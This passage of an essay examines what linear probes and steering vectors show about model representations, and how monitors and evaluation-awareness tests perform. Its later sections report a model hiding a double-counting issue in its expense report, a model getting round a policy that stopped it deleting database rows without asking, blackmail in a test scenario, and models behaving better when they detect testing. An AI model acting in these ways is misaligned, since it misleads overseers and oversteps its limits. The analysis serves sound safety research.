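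Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Their objection to the definition has some merit, because a direction that encodes a concept can have a component that later layers ignore. For example, if the activation is (y, y) and the output is again h₂, the concept is encoded along (1, 1) and the network uses it, even though the first coordinate has no effect on the output.

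A component that later layers ignore is therefore not proof of an illusion. We can distinguish these two examples by patching only the second coordinate, which still transfers the whole effect when the activation is (y, y) but transfers nothing when it is (My, 0). The effect is an illusion when the part of the patch that affects the output does not change with the concept in unmodified activations.

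### Joining two unrelated directions

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a broader problem, in which neither direction needs to be disconnected or dormant. They define a *discriminative direction* as one that linearly separates a concept's two values with a margin, so that all inputs with one value score above some positive threshold and all inputs with the other score below the negative of that threshold. A *steering direction* determines the output whenever an activation's score along it is far enough above or below zero. A *parasite feature* uses a discriminative direction to decide how far to move an activation along an unrelated steering direction.

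Their thought experiment starts with a language model that correctly uses singular and plural verbs. They add one neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. No later layer reads this neuron, so the model's outputs don't change. Yet a direction halfway between the gender neuron and the direction for number can make it look as if gender controlled the verb.

For example, suppose each activation is a pair (gender, number), where number is −1 for singular, and the model predicts a plural verb when number is positive. "The man" is (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1). Patching from "the woman" to "the man" along (1, 1)/√2 gives (0, 0), which is on the boundary between singular and plural. If gender were −3 for "the man" and +3 for "the woman", the same patch would give (0, 2) and a plural verb.

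A more flexible patch works even with the original values. Let r be the direction it reads and w the direction it writes, with r·w = 1, so that the patched activation is

h_B + [r·(h_A − h_B)]w.

With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the result is (1, 1), so "the man" now gets a plural verb. Patching between two masculine subjects changes nothing. The intervention behaves exactly as if the model followed the rule "feminine subjects take plural verbs", although the model never uses the gender neuron.

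*Distributed alignment search* trains a change of coordinates so that swapping one coordinate between inputs has the effect that a proposed algorithm predicts. If the change of coordinates is a rotation, the search must read and write along the same direction. With other invertible linear maps, the read and write directions can differ.

Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map can join two directions even if the network itself does not connect them, provided the classes are sufficiently far apart and tightly clustered. Let k be the distance an activation moves along the steering direction per unit of difference between two inputs along the discriminative direction. Under that condition, some k is large enough that the difference between inputs from different classes pushes any activation across the decision boundary, but small enough that the difference between inputs from the same class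 never does.

The conditions are easy to satisfy on a small training set. When there are no more activations than adjustable weights, a hyperplane can usually fit even random labels with scores of exactly 1 and −1, so neither class has any spread along the hyperplane's normal. If a steering direction exists and no activation lies exactly at its threshold, the search can link these labels to the output. Success on new inputs rules out such memorisation, but it doesn't show that the network uses the link.

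### Gender, addition and sentiment

Sutter and colleagues tested the idea in ordinary trained models, without adding a neuron. In Pythia-1B, they searched for an intervention that made feminine subjects take plural verbs and masculine subjects take singular ones. They used a rotation followed by an invertible linear map of two coordinates. The intervention had a strong effect on new sentences in many layers, while a rotation alone had a weaker effect. English has no such rule, so the result is good evidence that the search can link unrelated features.

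The addition experiment matters more because its hypothesis was plausible. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one from the units to the tens, while adding 18 and 11 does not. If a model stores this carry as a feature, copying the feature's value from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama-3.1-8B, a rotation had failed to find such a feature, but the more flexible map succeeded.

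The same method could make the presence of a carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. No method of addition would need all these features, so being able to change the answer by 10 is weak evidence that the model carries the one using the feature the search found. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions the search had found, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points.

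A small drop does not prove that the model did not use these dimensions, since other parts of a network can compensate for a removed component. The experiment also does not rule out a carry feature that exists elsewhere in the model or is encoded nonlinearly.

Sutter and colleagues found a similar link in a sentiment task. The learned intervention changed whether a sentence seemed to be about food or entertainment, and this made the intended answer, "positive" or "negative", about 37 times as likely relative to the other, on average. The adjectives that expressed the sentiment stayed the same.

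These cases differ from Makelov and colleagues' illusion because both directions can be active in normal use, so checking that later layers respond to each part of v wouldn't detect them. The vectors that Wu, Arora and colleagues trained for both detection and steering could have the same problem, because the sum of one direction that detects the concept and another that steers the output could also do well on both tasks.

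### Evidence that a vector represents the concept

The best comparison uses unmodified activations. Sutter and colleagues moved activations to many points in the plane found by their search and recorded the output at each point. For real subject-verb agreement, the unmodified activations of singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. In the gender and addition tasks, the two classes were also separate, but moving activations along the line that separated them did not change the output, and only moving them in another direction did.

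This comparison suggests splitting a proposed vector into the part that best reads the concept and the part that best changes the output. If the vector represents the concept, unmodified activations should vary along the second part as the concept varies. The angle between the two parts is less informative because it depends on the choice of coordinates.

Another check is to swap whole activations between inputs that differ only in the concept. In the gender example, the swap would not change the verb, because "the man" and "the woman" both take a singular verb. A successful swap shows that the activation carries the relevant information, but not which direction carries it. The case for v becomes much stronger if the average difference between such pairs also points along v, and if replacing each score along v with the average score weakens the model's normal response to the concept.

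A search that can adapt to the data also needs deliberately absurd controls. The experimenter can keep the number of examples and the kind of map the same, but use the search to try to connect gender to verb number, or a carry to a change of 3. If the search succeeds as often on these controls as on the real hypothesis, its success is not evidence for that hypothesis. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks serve the same purpose for probes.

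Finally, a represented concept should have the right effects in computations that the experimenter did not use to choose the vector. A vector that only makes one chosen word more likely fails this test. The edits to the Othello network passed it, because the network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

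## What each claim supports when a model is steered or audited

Most uses of a probe or a steering vector don't require proof that the network represents the concept with that direction. Much less evidence can be enough for a monitor, but a claim about what a model believes needs more than a probe or a steering run alone can provide. Problems arise when someone collects evidence for one purpose and uses it for another.

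### From a large margin to a safe model

Several common inferences add up to the following argument:

1. Gradient descent favours solutions with a large margin.
2. So a trained network represents concepts linearly.
3. So a linear probe finds the concept's direction.
4. So adding or removing that direction controls the related behaviour.
5. So a clean probe reading, or a successful steering run, shows that the model is safe in that respect, for example that it does not deceive its users.

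The theorems behind the opening statement describe which separator gradient descent converges to when the classes are already separable. To conclude that a network represents truth or deception linearly, we also need the premise that the training task forces the network to encode that concept in a linearly readable form at the chosen layer. Perfect training accuracy establishes this premise for the trained label at the last layer. For any other concept or layer, the evidence has to come from a probe tested on new activations, with a control task and an untrained network for comparison, and the theorems add nothing to that evidence.

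Even when a concept is linearly represented, a probe can find a direction other than the one that encodes it. Inferring claim 3 from claim 2 assumes that no other property matches the training labels and that the probe's readout direction is close to the encoding direction. Test data in which the likely confounders disagree with the concept can show whether the probe follows the concept or a confounder. Pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept can show how activations move when it changes.

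Steering along a direction controls a model's behaviour only if the later layers respond as intended, and a steering test is needed to establish this. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could detect hallucinations but that steering did not correct them in any of the seven models tested. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no correlation between how far a vector separated its two classes and how well it steered. The effect of removing a direction has to be tested separately.

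Calling a model safe generalises from an experiment to everything the model will do in deployment. A negative probe reading shows only that the activation did not look like the probe's positive examples. A successful steering run shows that the model behaved well on the tested inputs with the vector applied, but not how it behaves without the vector. A safety claim also requires that the tests cover the inputs that matter, and that the unsafe behaviour cannot arise through a mechanism that the probe or the vector misses. Tests on known bad cases can provide some of this evidence, but a monitor that catches all of 300 such cases might still miss 1% of them in the long run.

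### What a monitor needs

A monitor that only flags cases for review needs the concept, or something reliably correlated with it, to be decodable from the activations that occur in deployment. It also needs a false-positive rate low enough for reviewers to cope. The probe doesn't have to be linear or find a direction that the network uses.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) describe such a monitor in detail in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Because the language model computes the activations anyway, a probe needs less than a ten-thousandth of the compute required for a second language model to judge every request.

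The simplest probe in the comparison computed a linear score at every token of the prompt and averaged the scores. It missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones, which the researchers made by adding whole code repositories to a harmful request. Averaging is a poor way to find such a request because a 900-token request in a 900,000-token prompt supplies only a thousandth of the scores.

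The information was still present in the long prompts. Another version of the linear probe, which used the highest value of a moving average of the scores, missed only 1.7% of the long attacks. But it also flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. A more complex probe, which learned how much weight to give each token, missed 88% of long attacks when Kramár and colleagues trained it only on short prompts. Training it on long prompts as well cut this to 1.3%, at 22 times the training cost. The probe they selected for further experiments transforms each activation with a small neural network, then computes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. It missed 3% of the long attacks without training on any long prompts.

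These results concern decodability, and they show that a probe's performance depends heavily on the input distribution. A developer who had tested the simplest probe only on short prompts would have found that it worked fairly well as a monitor. Its failure on long prompts also does not show that the model failed to recognise the attacks in them.

### A worked example with a 1 per cent base rate

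Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 prompts are attacks, so the base rate is 1%. What the reviewers need to know is the share of alarms that are attacks:

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f),

where π is the base rate, t the share of attacks that the monitor catches, and f its false-positive rate. The table applies this formula to the error rates that Kramár and colleagues measured for their selected probe. Each row assumes that all the traffic is of one kind.

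| Traffic | False-positive rate | Attacks caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, harmless prompts mostly ordinary requests | 0.7% | 91 | 69 | 57% |
| Long, harmless prompts mostly ordinary requests | 1.23% | 97 | 122 | 44% |
| Short, harmless prompts all about security | 6.71% | 91 | 664 | 12% |
| Conversations, harmless ones all about security | 11.48% | 74 | 1,137 | 6% |

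With ordinary short prompts, reviewers would look at about 160 of every 10,000 prompts, and more than half of those 160 would be attacks. On a website for security professionals, seven out of eight alarms from the same probe at the same threshold would be false. If attacks made up one prompt in 10,000 instead of one in 100, only 1.3% of alarms on ordinary short prompts would be correct.

Whether such numbers are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Blocking every flagged user would be hard to justify in most of these cases, but passing the prompt to a more expensive classifier would cost little. Kramár and colleagues did this with a *cascade*, which uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and a language model's result otherwise. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although their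 error bars overlapped.

AUROC alone is not enough to predict how a monitor will perform when positive cases are rare. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes probes trained on synthetic conversations to recognise situations in which a model's mistake could seriously harm the user. On real conversations from other sources, their mean AUROC was above 0.91. If the scores of the two classes were Gaussian with equal variance, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.91 would catch only 33% of positive cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. To catch 90%, it would have to flag 27% of negative cases. If 1% of all cases were positive, about 97% of its alarms would then be false. The paper recommends using the probes as the first stage of a cascade, which fits these numbers better than acting on their alarms directly.

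A monitor with an excellent AUROC may still be detecting something other than its intended target. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work in which a monitor's AUC of 0.998 did not mean that it identified malicious content. It also cites a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 that made an AI agent succeed less often once its warnings triggered interventions. Intervening can do harm even when detection is good, because each false alarm can interrupt a run that was going well.

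The probability of an attack when a probe raises no alarm also depends on the base rate. If the selected probe raises no alarm on a short prompt, the probability falls from 1% to about 0.09%. If the simplest probe raises no alarm on a long prompt, the probability stays at about 1%, because this probe would almost certainly have missed an attack. The absence of an alarm is evidence against an attack only to the extent that the monitor has caught known cases of the same kind.

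A monitor should also outperform simpler alternatives. In *Detection Without Correction*, the confidence of the model's own output detected hallucinations about as well as the probes, or better, in every model above 410 million parameters. The paper proposes a narrower role for probes when the system must act before the model writes anything, for example by looking up a source first. Detection is also useful on its own for the errors that Liu could not correct by steering. A probe for wrong medical answers had an AUROC of only 0.610 on the test questions, but this was 0.041 higher than the best of five uncertainty measures that also needed just one answer. A system could use the probe to decide when not to answer.

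### Evaluations of deception probes

Deception is harder to detect because the most interesting cases may not look like the training examples. Jayabahu cites a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive reached AUROCs of 0.96–0.999 on new cases of strategic deception. Later results were much worse. In a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, the mean AUROC across four models fell to 0.376 on new kinds of data after further reinforcement learning, even though this training never rewarded the models for evading the probe. Natarajan and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.374 for models prompted to deceive.

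All these scores measure decodability by a particular probe on a particular set of cases. The high scores show that a linear probe can detect deception of the kinds tested. The scores below 0.5 show that the probe would fail as a monitor after the change. These low scores do not show that the models stopped representing the truth, because aliasing in the training data can also produce them.

An auditor comparing models or prompts also has to choose whether to retrain the probe for each one or keep it fixed. Across the 14 system prompts that Jayabahu tried on Llama, the retrained probes had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, while the fixed reference probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Someone who saw only the retrained probes' results might wrongly conclude that some prompts make the model hide the truth. Keeping the probe fixed avoids this mistake when only the prompt changes.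 When the model's weights change, a fixed probe can fail because the same information has moved to another direction, so an auditor needs results from both fixed and retrained probes.

### Changing behaviour

Someone who wants a model to write more politely, or to stop wrapping its answers in code fences, needs to test a steering vector on new inputs, with controls and a check for side effects. A probe is optional, because how the vector was found doesn't affect what the test shows.

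In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, ten examples were enough to find a useful direction, and a hundred or more allowed stronger steering before the text became incoherent. Hallucination, deception and power-seeking were among the easiest behaviours to increase, while constraints such as starting every sentence with a vowel often failed. These results support the paper's warning that anyone who can edit a model's activations can easily make it behave badly. The paper also takes them as a sign that the misaligned behaviours have "distinct, coherent representations in the activation space", but the results do not support that conclusion, because a vector can steer a model without representing the concept.

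A failed steering test rules out a large effect of the tested vectors at the tested layers and strengths. It is weak evidence about other vectors and doesn't show whether the concept is decodable. The failure is more informative if the same code can steer a behaviour that is known to be steerable, as Liu's did for refusal, and if the confidence interval is narrow enough to exclude any effect large enough to matter.

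### Steering a model during a safety test

Developers also use steering to check their own tests. A model that can tell it is being tested might behave better than it would in real use. If bad behaviour increases when developers suppress the model's representation of being tested, that suggests the ordinary test results were too favourable.

Anthropic reported such an experiment in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document that describes the model and the tests Anthropic ran on it. The researchers computed four vectors from contrasting prompts. Two used system prompts that indicated either a test or real use, one contrasted fiction with reality, and one contrasted an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with an AI having a conversation. They subtracted each vector at all layers, at about the highest strength that did not disrupt the output. The control vectors came from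 pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

Only the vector for testing versus conversation had a clear effect; the three other vectors and the controls had much smaller ones. With this vector, the model mentioned less often that it might be in a test, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly because it cooperated more with harmful requests and harmful system prompts. That rate was higher than for Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 without steering, but still lower than for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

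This is evidence that one vector changes the behaviour. It is less certain that the vector does so by suppressing awareness of the test, though the fall in mentions of testing supports that reading. But Anthropic also notes that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, suppressing this could make the model more compliant in real use too, and the rise would not mean that the model had been behaving well to look good to the testers.

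The small effects of the other three vectors are hard to interpret for a different reason, because these vectors also did little to reduce mentions of testing. Awareness of the test may not affect behaviour, or the vectors may have failed to suppress it. A null result would count as evidence of good behaviour in real use only if the researchers had first shown that the vector removed that awareness.

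Controls of the kind Anthropic used can have large effects. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, repeated the method on GLM-5, a model with public weights, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. According to Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary of the team's post, a vector from sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector for test awareness. The model usually resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, but when steered towards the top shelf it often said that it was in a test and never blackmailed anyone. The team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal a real effect of test awareness, but it wants more evidence.

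If a vector about bookshelves can change the rate of blackmail, researchers need many such vectors to find out how large an effect an irrelevant contrast typically has. Laboratories therefore have more reason to increase their use of unrelated contrasts than to reduce it, although the summary concludes that these contrasts are an invalid baseline and should be relied on less. If a test-awareness vector has no more effect than an irrelevant one, it will rank first in a group with 19 controls only 5% of the time. With four awareness vectors and four controls, one of the awareness vectors would have the largest effect half the time by chance. Confidence intervals computed across transcripts do not account for this variation between vectors.

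Random vectors are an easier control to beat. A commenter on the LessWrong post *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* repeated its experiment in what they described as a rush. The model's power-seeking score was 19 without steering, 24 with a random Gaussian vector and 33 with the original vector. The commenter then split the original vector into an "evaluator-only" part, which raised the score to 42, and a "criterion-only" part, which lowered it to 13. If the result holds up, a vector that seemed to represent one idea was a mixture of two with opposite effects.

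A stronger check uses a model whose behaviour in real use is already known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, the source of the system prompts for two of Anthropic's vectors, describes a model that researchers trained to write Python type hints during tests but not in deployment. Suppressing the model's awareness of the test with a steering vector made it act as it does in deployment. The researchers could confirm this because they knew how the model behaved when deployed, which no one knows for a newly trained commercial model. This is good evidence that the method can work, though a deliberately trained behaviour may be easier to steer than one that arose on its own.

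Steering results from one model may not hold for another. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering towards or away from test awareness significantly changed safety-related behaviour in several open models, but the effects differed between models.

### Saying what a model believes or intends

"The model believes that this is a test" implies that the model has a variable that tracks whether this is a test, and that the variable affects what the model does. A probe that can tell tests from real use is not enough to support this claim. It also requires a successful intervention, and evidence that the probe and the intervention involve the same variable in unmodified activations. Swapping activations between matched inputs and replacing scores with their average can help test whether they do.

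Anthropic's summary of the tests on Claude Sonnet 5 separated what the model represented from how it behaved. The model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but awareness of being tested had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. Evidence from the representations alone would have made the model look more strategic than the behavioural evidence suggests.

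Other passages claim more than the evidence supports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates an activation into a short description in words. In one task, the model audited expenses and detected that two rules would count the same receipt twice. Its visible reasoning contained a plan to include both charges and note the overlap. At the same tokens, the descriptions included "maybe the grader is lenient", although the prompt didn't mention a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without the note.

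The descriptions are evidence that information about grading was decodable, by a decoder far more flexible than a linear probe. A decoder that writes fluent sentences may also add details that the activation does not contain. The descriptions do not establish that the model left out the note because it expected a lenient grader. To test that causal claim, an experimenter could replace the information about grading at those tokens and check whether the note reappears, then make an equally large unrelated change as a control. The system card's section on these descriptions reports no such intervention.

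In another case, a policy stopped the model from deleting rows in a database, and the model used a workaround without asking. The descriptions just before this step mentioned user approval that had never been given. Anthropic writes that these descriptions "suggested that the model believed" the user had approved. This wording is cautious, but the same evidence is missing. If the model did act on such a belief, correcting the information should make it stop and ask.

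The system card's examples also can't be used to estimate how common such thoughts are, because the researchers mostly used an early version of the model and looked at transcripts that other monitors had already flagged. This is a sensible way to find problems worth investigating, and that kind of monitoring doesn't require a claim about belief.

A null result is especially weak evidence here. In the same system card, AISI reports that Claude Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8% of runs in one evaluation, but when asked directly, it could tell real deployment data from synthetic copies with 95% accuracy. AISI therefore does not treat the low rate of mentions as proof that the model is unaware, and says that the model's good results may not predict its behaviour in real use. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post about an earlier model, similarly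 complains that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever the model does not write down.

The problem remains when auditors examine the model's internals. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that an analysis of the model's internals found awareness of testing in about 29% of audit scenarios. The summary suggests that behaviour in the other 71% is a more reliable guide to real use. That depends on how many cases of awareness the analysis missed. If it detected half of all cases and raised no false alarms, the model was aware of the test in 58% of scenarios, including 41% of those in which the analysis found no awareness.

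Attributing an intention to a model requires even more evidence than attributing a belief. If changing a model's representation of an outcome changes one answer, the representation influences that answer. To say that the model aims at the outcome, we would also want evidence that it chooses different actions in different situations because they lead to that outcome, which a test of one vector in one scenario cannot provide.

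### When a tool works without a theory

A monitor or steering vector can be useful without an account of the underlying representation, as long as we can test it directly for its purpose. Kramár and colleagues built a useful monitor without establishing how Gemini represents cyberattacks. If a developer has labelled examples from deployment, measured error rates and a plan for responding to alarms, an account of the representation would add little to the case for using the monitor. The same is true of a steering vector, such as one that reliably removes code fences, if its effect has been measured and its side effects are acceptable.

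Demanding such an account could do harm if it delayed a monitor that takes little compute and catches most attacks. A correct account also doesn't guarantee a good monitor, because a probe could read exactly the variable that the network uses and still raise too many false alarms.

The reply is weaker where direct tests are impossible. Kramár and colleagues found that their probes failed on long prompts by inserting known attacks into code and counting the misses. That test cannot be run for a kind of deception that no one has yet observed in the model. A monitor for such deception must work on cases unlike any its developers have labelled, so the only guide to whether a probe will keep working is the reason it works now. A probe that tracks the variable the model uses to decide what to say is more likely to keep working than one that tracks the wording of an instruction to lie.
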